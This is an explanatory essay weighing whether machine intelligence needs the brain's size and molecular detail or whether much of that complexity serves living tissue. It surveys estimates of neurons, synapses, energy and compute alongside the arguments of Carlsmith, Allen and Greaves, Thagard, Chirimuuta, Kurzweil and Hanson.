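# Does intelligence need the brain's complexity, or are brains complex because they are alive?

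## What a lower bound on intelligence would mean

Some researchers think an intelligent system must be at least as complex as the human brain, with its tens of billions of cells and the molecular machinery inside each one. Others think much of this complexity exists because living tissue has to feed, repair, grow and reproduce itself, and that a machine could be intelligent without it.

The disagreement is about a lower bound, meaning the least amount of some resource (cells, energy, computing) that any design would need to do a given task. Most of the evidence comes from brains, which for a long time were the only systems that did such tasks. How much we can infer from that evidence about a lower bound depends partly on basic facts about brains and artificial networks, and partly on what a single working example can prove.

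### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching extensions (dendrites) that receive signals from other neurons, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. It affects other neurons through synapses, junctions where branches of its axon meet them, usually at their dendrites.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, gives the standard account of how neurons signal to each other. Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms (ions) inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, the spike, runs down the axon. At the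 axon's tips, the spike lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemical messengers. These cross a narrow gap to the receiving neuron and open channels there, raising or lowering its voltage. Neuroscientists often summarize the size of this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with both cells' past activity, and most neuroscientists think learning works largely through such changes.

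Carlsmith also lists signalling mechanisms that this account leaves out. Some chemicals diffuse widely through the space between cells, some neurons have direct electrical connections, and the brain's non-neuronal cells (glia), which biologists long regarded as support cells, may take part in processing. One of the main disputes is how much these mechanisms matter to what a brain can do.

The usual figure for the human brain is about 86 billion neurons, with a similar number of other cells. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues obtained the neuron count in 2009 from the brains of four men. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates that four brains support only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. Lent's group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got data that support an average between 61 and 73 billion, but Lent still defends the familiar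 figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). This uncertainty matters little to the argument over lower bounds, where the relevant estimates differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

Synapse counts are rougher. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) found published averages ranging from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron. A standard textbook gives about 10^14 synapses (a hundred trillion) for the whole brain, while another source gives 1.5 × 10^14 for just the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* puts the total at 10^14 to 10^15 or more, which is a reasonable working range.

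The brain does all of this on about 20 watts, roughly what a ceiling fan uses at low speed, according to *Making BREAD*. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* puts the brain at 2 percent of body weight but 20 percent of the energy a person uses at rest.

### Artificial networks and how engineers count their computing

An artificial neural network is loosely based on this arrangement. It consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and each connection multiplies the number passing through it by a weight. The weights, along with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) describes how training sets them in one kind of language network. The weights start out random. The network then receives huge amounts of text with some words hidden and outputs a guess for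 each one, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the guesses match the hidden words.

The common comparison between a parameter and a synapse is loose. Both determine how strongly one unit affects another, but a parameter is a single number that in most systems stays fixed after training, whereas a synapse is a living structure with its own chemistry, and its strength changes on several timescales.

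A network's computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Running compute is the computation a trained system uses while it works, and training compute is the total used to train it. The two can differ greatly. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

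A computer needs memory as well as arithmetic, and it has to move data to where the arithmetic happens. Designs can trade one of these resources for another. For example, a table of ready-made answers would need hardly any arithmetic but an impractically large amount of storage. So anyone claiming a lower bound has to specify which resource it applies to and what they assume about the others.

### Size, detail and design information

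"Complexity" has at least three meanings in this debate. Size is how many parts a system has, such as neurons, synapses or parameters. Detail is how intricate each part is. A neuron with hundreds of kinds of interacting proteins has far more detail than a unit that adds up numbers. Design information is how much information it takes to specify the whole system.

A system can score low on one measure of complexity and high on another. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. The obstacle may be the detail inside the worm's neurons, or it may be how little of that detail researchers can measure. They can't tell which from the wiring diagram alone. Scientific American reported in a special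 edition on the brain that researchers have now mapped a fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. That map also doesn't yet show what each connection does.

A very large brain can also develop from comparatively little design information. Nowinski calculated that a bare list of which neuron connects to which, for 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, would fill about 6 petabytes, or 6 million gigabytes. The genome is far too short to hold such a list. Instead, the wiring arises as growing cells interact through signalling molecules and physical contact, and experience then adjusts it.

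A claim about one sense of complexity therefore does not carry over to another. Even if someone showed that a task needs 10^14 connections, each connection might not have to be as intricate as a synapse. Likewise, even if someone proved that single neurons perform elaborate computations, a machine might not need elaborate parts, because a cluster of simple units might perform the same computations as one neuron.

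### Intelligence as performance

"Intelligence" here means performance on cognitive tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide it into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They judge a system by what it accomplishes in each faculty, not by how it does so. Carlsmith similarly treats a task as a required relationship between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it.

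This choice leaves out consciousness. A system that matches a person on every such task might or might not have experiences, and researchers can study lower bounds on performance without knowing whether it does. The choice also leaves out tasks peculiar to biological tissue, and where a task needs a body, it counts only the brain's share of the work. Some restriction of this kind is needed because if intelligence meant thinking the way a brain does, the brain's complexity would be necessary by definition.

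The time limit in Carlsmith's example matters too, because a slow machine with few working parts can often do what a fast one does if it has more time. A minimum number of FLOP/s therefore makes sense only with a deadline.

### From a working example to a lower bound

Suppose a brain does some task with an amount *R* of a resource, and let *m* be the least amount with which any possible design could do the same task. The brain is an existence proof that *R* is enough, so *m* ≤ *R*. This is an upper bound on *m*, which could still be anywhere from *R* down to almost nothing, so the brain's example doesn't show that the task requires *R*.

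A horse can pull a cart, and it has a heart, a liver, an immune system and a good sense of smell. All this machinery is enough for pulling a cart, but a liver isn't necessary, because a small electric motor can move the same cart without one.

Carlsmith compares this to building a brick bridge over a river. Someone who knows of only one existing bridge can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do, because examining one bridge does not reveal the theoretical limits of bridge-building. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) applies the same reasoning to energy, in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued from the brain's low power use that thinking computers were a long way off. Sandberg calls the brain's energy use "merely a proof of existence" and argues that systems far less or far more efficient could well do the same mental work.

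*R* is a lower bound only if no design does better, and physics might show that none can. *The Limits of Intelligence* describes calculations by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators on how thin an axon can be. An axon about 150 to 200 nanometres in diameter has so few ion channels that one opening by accident can set off a spike, and axons in the cortex are already close to that size. This limit applies only to systems that signal with ion channels in a membrane. A bound on every design would have to rest on a law that applies to every design, such as the one that sets a minimum energy for erasing information. According to *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, the brain has almost reached that minimum.

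The premise could also follow from the mathematics of the task. Any method of finding the largest number in an unsorted list has to look at every entry, whatever machine it runs on. Such a minimum is much harder to prove for holding a conversation or designing an experiment. Still, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are close to the most efficient possible. For those tasks *R* would be close to *m*, and facts about the brain would bear directly on the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the suggestion.

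Or evolution might have reached the optimum. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth pointed out to Scientific American that the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals look nothing alike, yet their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events share the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, biologists usually infer that little room for improvement is left. In the same article, the neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert explains that engineers can redesign computer chips from scratch, but evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years. Both points are presented there as reasons to doubt that brains will evolve to be much smarter. But Reichert's point weakens Roth's as evidence for a lower bound, because the best that evolution can do with inherited parts need not be the best that any design can do. Roth's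 observation is good evidence about the best way to arrange neurons, but much weaker evidence about machines without neurons.

For some tasks the brain is far from the minimum. Sandberg notes that adding a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. But brains did not evolve to do arithmetic, so the example does not show how close they are to the optimum at seeing, moving or learning.

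The claim that *R* is a minimum is harder to prove than to refute. A single working system that uses less than *R* refutes it, while proving it requires an argument that covers all possible designs, including those nobody has thought of. If nobody has yet built such a system for a given task, people's judgments depend heavily on which model of the neuron they start from. Carlsmith found that some experts start with simple models that have had some success and ask for a reason to add more, while others start with the full biophysics and ask for a reason to leave anything out. Neuroscience is too incomplete for either group to easily satisfy the other.

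### The cost of running a system and the cost of finding it

A modest machine might be able to do everything a brain does and still be useless because nobody knows the right program for it. A four-digit combination lock opens with one setting, but a person who doesn't know it may have to try ten thousand. A lower bound on the resources needed to run a program is not a lower bound on the resources needed to find it, or vice versa.

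Machine learning finds software mostly through training, which uses computation and data to produce programs that nobody would otherwise know how to write. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself during training. Running a human brain takes 20 watts and the tissue that uses them, but developing its abilities also requires a childhood of learning and, on some ways of counting, hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Carlsmith warns that his estimates are of the computing that would be enough given the right software, and that such software may be very hard to create.

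Those who think complexity is necessary could use this distinction to defend a weaker claim, that reaching intelligence requires complexity even if having it doesn't. Perhaps a small, simple system could think as well as a person, but no feasible search would find it, and only large or intricate systems are easy enough to find.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that the brain's resources are enough for what it does. They disagree, or would answer with different degrees of confidence, on the following questions:

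- how much of the brain's tissue and energy goes on upkeep, the work of keeping cells alive and intact, as opposed to processing signals;
- which features of the brain exist because it has to grow from a single cell, pass through birth and serve a body of a certain size;
- how much of a neuron's molecular detail a model must include to do what the neuron does;
- how close the brain is to limits that physics sets for any computer, whatever its material;
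- what AI systems can do with a given amount of running compute, and how that compares with a brain;
- whether the fair comparison for training compute is one human lifetime or the whole of evolution;
- what brains still do better than machines, and whether copying more biological detail helps to close the gap.

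## The case that intelligence needs the brain's complexity

People who think intelligence needs the brain's complexity make different claims. Some expect machines to need far more computing than the usual estimates allow. Others think understanding is missing, and that faster computers won't supply it. A few hold that no amount of computing would be enough, because thinking depends on being alive. These claims rest on separate arguments, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

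### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review, responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI takes software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these by 2045.

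Their main reason is that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, which they call the complexity brake. They think the brake also affects attempts to duplicate a brain, because a scan shows where the brain's parts are, but a working model also needs to include how each part behaves. They expect the brake to slow AI research in the same way.

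In a passage that Arnold Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves argue that the brain is hard to understand because evolution and the environment have refined each of its structures and circuits individually for a particular job. A computer, by contrast, has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, so an engineer who understands one transistor understands them all. If Allen and Greaves are right, no short description covers the whole brain, and scientists have to work out its parts one at a time. Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to hold so many separate designs.

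The brake would limit how fast people can find the right software, but it has no bearing on how much computing that software would need. It also isn't a permanent barrier. *Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves, who suppose that a singularity "might one day occur", though only after a very long time.

Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objects that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. But this works only if the scan captures everything that matters, and a wiring diagram had not been enough to simulate the worm *C. elegans* when Carlsmith wrote. Allen and Greaves therefore have some evidence for their view about duplicating a brain.

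Their case is weaker when it comes to building an equivalent from scratch. Training can produce a program that nobody understands, let alone one that requires understanding the brain. Language models were developed this way without a matching advance in neuroscience. Each human ability that machines gain through training counts against the idea that AI has to wait for brain science, and a machine that matched people in every ability while neuroscience was still incomplete would refute it. The idea would be much more plausible if AI had stalled until a discovery about the brain allowed progress to resume.

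The complexity brake may also be less regular than its name suggests. AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves describe progress only qualitatively, and that we can't tell from slow progress and a distant goal whether the goal will be reached by a given date. One of Kling's readers said the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton's work mostly uncovered complexity nobody had known about.

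### Copying a system that has no specification

Also in 2011, the writer Timothy Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* discussed the duplication route alone. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested in an interview that engineers could scan a brain and run it on a computer without knowing in any detail how it works. The result would be an emulation, a computer model of a particular brain's parts that reproduces what the brain does.

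Lee thinks the ease with which computers emulate other computers is a misleading guide to simulating brains, because people designed computers to be easy to reason about. Someone writing an emulator for an old games console can look up which operations it has to reproduce, and can ignore how warm the chips get. The brain has no such specification, so a modeller who leaves out a detail can't look up whether it mattered. Natural selection also doesn't favour a system for being easy to analyse, so Lee expects brains to have at least some features that a computer can't simulate efficiently.

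Lee had earlier compared the problem to weather forecasting, where small errors in a model grow until the forecast is useless. He dropped the example after readers objected, "largely for good reasons", and used proteins instead. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which determines what the protein does. Biologists could read the chain's sequence and knew much of the chemistry, but they still had great trouble computing the shape. Computer scientists class the general folding problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Lee thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes. By analogy, even with a perfect brain scan and a full account of single neurons, simulating 100 billion neurons might still be impossible.

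The protein example no longer holds up well. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It learned from known structures and didn't simulate folding. Lee's readers had already pointed out that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which real proteins don't solve either. Proteins settle into shape through a physical process that resembles some of the search methods computers use. Simulating that process molecule by molecule still takes a lot of computing power, but for many purposes it turned out to be unnecessary.

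The growth of errors is harder to dismiss, though how much it matters depends on what the emulation is for. One reader distinguished predicting a brain from simulating one. A copy that soon had different thoughts from the original could still think perfectly well, just as a person who gets up five minutes late may have a different day but is no less intelligent. Similarly, a weather model can get the date of a storm wrong and still produce realistic storms. Errors are dangerous when they push the model out of its normal working range, so that its activity dies away or runs out of control. Another reader suspected that the mechanisms that keep a brain stable would be much harder to model than those that keep the Earth habitable.

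Lee argues that emulation requires either enough computing to simulate details that might not matter or enough understanding to know which ones to drop. His argument doesn't show that intelligence in general requires either. He wrote below his post that if strong AI ever came, he expected it to come from a high-level understanding of the brain, which programmers would re-implement with more conventional software. Hanson replied that only a tiny fraction of a biological signal processor's physical detail carries its signals. A successful emulation of even a small animal would support Hanson's view, provided it used simplified neurons, behaved like the animal in many different situations, and did not depend on anyone first working out what the circuits were for.

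### Counting molecules

Estimates of the brain's computing power usually start from neurons and synapses. Paul Thagard argues in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) that this leaves out much of what the brain computes with, because the brain works chemically as well as electrically.

A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds. Many of these proteins can act as switches that turn on or off when an enzyme attaches a small group of atoms to them. The reactions form chains in which one enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage, and many chains run at once. Thagard says that cells literally compute, citing mathematical work showing that chemical reactions can carry out any computation a digital computer can.

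Chemistry also changes which neurons can affect each other, and for how long. Nitric oxide diffuses through tissue and can reach many neurons without a synapse. Hormones arrive through the blood from glands elsewhere in the body. An electrical synapse passes on a signal in a few microseconds, and a fast chemical synapse does so within about two milliseconds. Slow chemical synapses work over seconds, and some of the small proteins that neurons release have effects lasting hours or days. The standard artificial networks of the time had nothing equivalent.

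Thagard then estimates how many calculations the brain performs per second. Kurzweil had multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 signals per second, which gives 2 × 10^16. Thagard counts proteins instead. A billion proteins in each of 100 billion neurons makes 10^20 possible processors, although he gives the product as 10^17. He multiplies this by a million to account for hormones acting over long distances, and gets 10^23 calculations per second. Correcting the error gives 10^26, which is five billion times Kurzweil's figure.

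Both steps of the calculation are doubtful. Thagard says he doesn't know how many neurons a single hormone-secreting neuron can influence, and he only supposes that it is a million. Even if that figure is right, there is no reason to apply it to every protein in the brain, and a hormone that reaches a million neurons carries the same message to all of them. Counting each protein as a processor also assumes that its changes of state are steps in the brain's thinking, but many proteins are doing upkeep. Thagard concedes that the protein count may not be legitimate and falls back on the claim that the brain has more computing elements than neurons. That claim is much easier to accept, but it doesn't yield a figure like 10^26.

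Thagard's argument is the one most directly about the amount of computing. But even a correct count would measure only how much computing the brain uses. To show that intelligence needs at least that much, Thagard would also have to show that nothing simpler could do what the molecules do.

His best evidence for that comes from people with damage that cuts the links between the brain's outer layer and areas important for emotion. They become very poor at making decisions, even though their verbal and mathematical abilities are intact. Thagard thinks this is because people use emotions to judge what matters, and he doubts that computers without anything similar could direct their own problem-solving outside routine situations. These cases show that human decision-making depends on a system for evaluating options, but not that the system has to consist of hormones and neurotransmitters. Thagard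 accepts that software might one day do the same job, though he suspects human emotions are too complex to program. He also expects computers to become highly intelligent in special areas by other means, as IBM's chess machine did.

A model neuron that left out most of the proteins and still produced the same output as the real cell would be evidence against the molecular estimate. So would a machine that did open-ended human work, including deciding what to work on, with computing power near or below Kurzweil's figure.

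### Organisms, algorithms and new uses for things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that a system that only runs algorithms cannot have general intelligence, however fast it is.

The argument builds on affordances, a psychologist's term for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. Intelligent agents keep finding new affordances, often by improvising. For example, someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxy rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape.

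Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another. An engine block drives a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a holder for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Someone who knows that it makes a good paperweight can't deduce from this that its corners will crack a coconut. They think an algorithm can combine the categories and rules it started with in a vast number of ways, but can't discover a property that wasn't at least implicit in them.

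They argue that organisms escape this limit because their parts continually build and maintain one another. An organism therefore has needs, and events can be good or bad for it. This gives it goals of its own, which make some features of the world relevant and others not. An algorithm has no basis for telling relevant features from irrelevant ones, because nothing matters to it.

Giving the algorithm a body doesn't help, in their view. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts using only an engine block. Moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it would have no way to know that this discovery was useful while a move to the left was not, and no signal that it was getting closer to its goal until the coconut broke.

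This argument makes life the requirement and has little to do with the brain's size or detail. Roli and colleagues say that even bacteria, which have no neurons, must be able to exploit new opportunities to some limited extent. A larger or more intricate computer would be no closer to being alive. Roli and colleagues leave open the possibility of machines made from living cells.

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* anticipates the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody put there. It answers that designers still choose the data and the measure of success. It also argues that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing the system does comes from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replied that a language model's weights are exactly such a history,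 built up during training. That reply seems right about memory, but it doesn't address the point about needs, because weights don't keep themselves in existence.

The coconut example raises a harder problem for the argument. Roli and colleagues agree that a program could find the new use if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that hitting things on such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. A person who has the idea presumably relies on much the same knowledge, so the argument depends on how much human improvisation such general knowledge can cover. Roli and colleagues argue that it will always fall short somewhere, and compare the gap to Gödel's theorem that formal systems of arithmetic leave some true statements unprovable. But they also say that such statements rarely matter in practice, and that people can always extend a model to include a new behaviour. Even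 if this limit is real, machines could still match people at nearly everything.

Their description of AI is also out of date. In 2022 they wrote that AI had succeeded only in narrow domains, cited GPT-3 as a recent achievement, and noted that a planning program usually can't recognise faces. Single systems can now handle both kinds of task. The argument doesn't formally depend on this description, but the description made the conclusion easier to believe.

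The natural way to test this claim is to give a machine unfamiliar objects and a problem that nobody had prepared it for. If it regularly improvised as well as people do, that would count against the claim. Defenders could answer that its training must have contained the solution implicitly, but if they gave that answer whatever the machine did, no observation could count against the claim. If the question is only how well a machine performs, a good enough imitation of agency is sufficient. Roli and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation, and that their argument would then perhaps be "of no practical importance".

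Jaeger (2023) softens the earlier paper's conclusion, calling true artificial general intelligence, "beyond mere mimicry", extremely unlikely rather than impossible within the current algorithmic framework. He contrasts the small world of an algorithm, where every problem is already well defined, with the large world in which organisms live. The notes to Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) describe the fundamental difference as the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. This version is easier to test because researchers can give a system a broad aim and see whether it picks good problems.

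### Whether anyone could program a brain

In his book *The Brain, In Theory*, Romain Brette also asks researchers to think about brains in biological terms, but his argument is different. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), he argues against the idea that the brain is a computer. A computer is programmable, meaning a user can change some of its elements at will to make it do what they want. Brette denies that brains have any such elements.

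He argues that neither evolution nor learning programs the brain. Genes specify proteins and constrain development but do not set the strengths of synapses. When an animal learns, its synapses change according to their own processes, and a cat, for example, can't rewire itself to play chess.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that a network of simple on-off units can carry out any logical function, given the right connection weights. This mathematical result seems to count against the need for complexity, but Brette replies that somebody has to choose those weights. In the model, the modeller sets them from outside, whereas in a brain synaptic strengths are part of the process itself. He compares the network to a heap of transistors, which nobody calls a computer even though it could also compute anything if someone wired it up correctly.

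This weakens one quick argument that machines can do whatever brains do, because the theorem about simple units doesn't by itself show how a brain works. Brette's argument doesn't set a minimum complexity for computing or understanding, and he doesn't use it to argue that machines can't be intelligent. His claim that brains aren't programmable would be refuted if neuroscientists could give an animal any skill they chose by setting its synapses, but not if a machine became intelligent with fixed parameters.

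Brette's account is also a problem for Allen and Greaves, whose argument requires evolution to have shaped each structure precisely for its job. According to Brette, mutations have mostly general effects, such as a bigger brain or a different pattern of folds, and the genome contains no map of the brain, even at the level of whole areas.

### The cost of moving to another material

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta focuses more on what computers could do in practice than on what they could do in principle. She points out that even a formal description that captured everything a brain does would be useless if running it took a data centre the size of Asia.

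She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a description that accounts for everything researchers have observed it do and that people could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material. Digital computers meet this definition, but she thinks brains don't. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run but omit too much, including all the chemistry, while a model of every relevant molecule would take too many resources to run.

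Chirimuuta expects no workable compromise because of efficiency. Suppose a person sends messages by moving a forearm. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm carries one bit. If the angle counts as well, it carries much more, limited by how finely the receiver can distinguish angles. But a code that relies on how an elbow bends is hard to transfer to a candle or a flag. In general, signals that use the particular properties of a material can carry more information but are harder to transfer to another material. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and maintain, so Chirimuuta expects natural selection to have favoured brains that use as many properties of their cells as possible. She argues from how scarce energy shaped nervous systems, whereas Krauss, and later Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, argued from how much energy computers use.

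This is good reason to think a digital copy of a brain would need more resources than the brain does. It doesn't show how much more, or that every molecular detail matters to thinking. Chirimuuta accepts that cells also have to control noise and prevent unwanted reactions, which limits how many of their properties can carry signals. Spikes are a partial exception in her own account. Neurons use them for fast, long-distance signals even though local chemistry uses fewer resources, and she grants that electrical signals look less tied to one material than chemical ones do. She also cites a study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of part of the cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Her case would weaken if simplified models kept succeeding as researchers tested them on more of what brain tissue does.

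She concludes that "human-like" general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. She means a machine that gains the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence. For anyone who judges intelligence by performance, the alien form counts, and her argument applies to only one way of achieving intelligence.

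Chirimuuta suggests making the claim more precise by estimating how much computing it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signalling in a single neural circuit. The result would help show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply, which could grow, or a demand so large that no technology could meet it.

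## The case that brains are complex because they are alive and evolved

On the opposing view, much of the brain's complexity comes from having to live and grow, not from thinking. Proponents disagree about how much of that complexity a machine could leave out, and not all of them expect the resulting machine to need little computing power.

### Life support inside the neuron

Kurzweil makes the boldest version of this case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he writes that most of a human neuron's complexity is "devoted to maintaining its life-support functions, not its information-processing capabilities". He gives no source for this and no way of measuring it. To check the claim, a biologist would have to find a way to quantify a cell's complexity, then sort its parts by function.

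Part of the claim is easy to accept. Liver and skin cells also have to make proteins, burn fuel and clear away waste, using much the same equipment as neurons, so having that equipment is not what lets a cell take part in thinking.

Separating the parts that compute from those that keep the cell alive is harder, because many do both. The pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the cell from swelling with water, but they also maintain the voltage that a spike depends on. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) argues that proteins, combined with local voltages, process a lot of information even in neurons that aren't firing, and that neurons adjust the activity of their genes as they handle everyday information. If he is right, some of what looks like upkeep is also part of the computation. Thagard's much larger estimate of the brain's computing power relies on the same possibility.

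Kurzweil's better argument is that a system is often simpler to describe at a higher level. The physics of a single transistor is complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers. Likewise, a single insulin-producing cell has enormously complicated biochemistry, most of it common to all human cells, but modelling how the whole pancreas regulates insulin is much easier than modelling that one cell in detail. Kurzweil's *Another Formula for Intelligence* reduces the neuron's contribution to adding up hundreds or thousands of weighted inputs and firing if the total passes a threshold.

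He supports this with working models. He cites an estimate by Hans Moravec and others that simulating what a brain region does takes about a thousandth of the computing needed to simulate every dendrite and synapse in it in detail. He also cites an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, that connected electronic neurons to real ones from spiny lobsters. The mixed network settled into a stable pattern of firing, as an all-biological network did, even though the electronic neurons had no metabolism. But a human cortex does much more than settle into a pattern, and the experiment didn't test whether simplified neurons can learn as real ones do.

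Kurzweil also quotes the computational neuroscientist Anthony Bell, who draws the opposite conclusion. Bell points out that molecular processes control how sensitive a neuron is, which patterns of spikes it can produce and how likely new synapses are to form. He thinks nobody who studies these processes seriously and honestly can treat the neuron as a separate level of computing.

Kurzweil also argues from the amount of design information in the genome. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that he thinks it would compress to between 30 and 100 million, of which slightly more than half describes the brain's initial state. The cerebellum has more than half of the brain's neurons, but the genome describes its basic wiring only once, and growth then repeats the pattern billions of times. This is a good reply to Allen and Greaves, who think evolution refined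 each circuit individually. It is less useful for the life-support claim, because we can't tell from the genome's size how much of the information about neurons is for upkeep. Kurzweil says that most of the brain's share of the genome describes the types of neurons and how they respond to stimulation, and only a little describes the wiring.

### Keeping signals separate

The transistor comparison works because engineers designed circuits so that simple formulas would describe them. Robin Hanson argues that evolution must have done something similar. His post *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, starts from the premise that any signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. A hearing aid, for example, has to turn quiet sounds into louder versions of the same sounds. But every physical device can vary in vastly more ways than the few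 that carry its signals. Its case vibrates, its temperature drifts and its atoms move around. If these variations had much effect on the signals, the device couldn't maintain the right relation between input and output.

Engineers therefore keep the signals as separate as possible from everything else, which Hanson calls decoupling. He allows an exception for signal-processing methods that need randomness, which almost any physical variation can supply. For millions of years, natural selection has favoured brains that perform particular functions, so he expects their signals to be decoupled too. A modeller would then need to find only which properties carry signals and how each part of the brain turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

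Hanson made the same argument in reply to Lee, who had compared simulating a brain to forecasting the weather and predicting how a protein folds. Hanson said that neither of those systems evolved to process signals, so there is no reason to expect a simple description of either. Brain cells did evolve to process signals, and researchers already had fairly good signal-processing models of some types. Lee objected that Hanson had earlier said engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, and now seemed to require understanding. Hanson answered that engineers need a decent model of each type of cell, but not an account of how the whole brain works.

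Hanson's main evidence is the cochlear implant, which about 200,000 people had when he wrote. It picks up sound with a microphone and stimulates the auditory nerve electrically. It reproduces none of the cell biology of the inner ear, yet people can use it for most of the practical purposes of hearing. Hanson expects that someone with one implant and one natural ear could tell them apart, but he thinks practical function is what matters. He adds that brains keep working after a knock on the head, and that people can still do most of what their jobs require on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters.

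The implant is good evidence about the ear but weaker evidence about the brain, because it replaces a sense organ whose output engineers partly understood, and a living brain still interprets the cruder signal. A device that replaced tissue involved in learning or deciding would be much better evidence. The drug example is ambiguous. It shows that the brain tolerates some disturbance to its chemistry, but drugs also change people's mood and judgement, as we would expect if some of that chemistry carries signals.

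The physicist Richard Jones rejects the comparison between brains and engineered devices. According to Hanson's *Reply to Jones on Ems* on Overcoming Bias, Jones says that integrated circuits separate the digital from the physical only because people designed them to. In a brain, processing information keeps changing the physical connections, and Jones thinks the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. Hanson replies that evolution also produces modular designs, such as organs, and that some computer chips can reconfigure their own circuits. He adds that Jones's argument would apply equally to muscles and lungs, which engineers model successfully without simulating molecules.

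That last reply is persuasive against the idea that nothing made of molecules can have a simpler description, but it doesn't show how simple the description of a brain would be. Hanson admits that nobody knows how many of a brain's properties carry signals. He argues only that they must be a tiny fraction of all its physical properties, and that could still be a very large number. Decoupling is even compatible with Chirimuuta's view that neurons signal with as many of their properties as they can, because a brain could keep its signals well separated from its upkeep and still have hundreds of signals in every neuron.

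### What cells can build

Sandberg describes more general constraints on evolution. Biology can use only what cells with a particular kind of metabolism can build, an organism has to build itself from the inside, and it has to solve the problems of a particular environment. Kurzweil adds that every protein has to be a shape that a chain of amino acids can fold into.

These limits also affect which methods a brain can use. Engineers often find good weights for an artificial network with calculations that use information from all over the network at once, but a synapse has access only to the information that reaches it. Sandberg thinks brains may use clever approximations to these calculations, but a computer can do them directly. If so, some of the brain's machinery may be there to get around a restriction that computers don't have.

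Sandberg also noted in 2016 that an artificial network could learn to recognise objects in about a week, while a baby takes many months. But this comparison covers only time, and machines usually need many more examples than children do.

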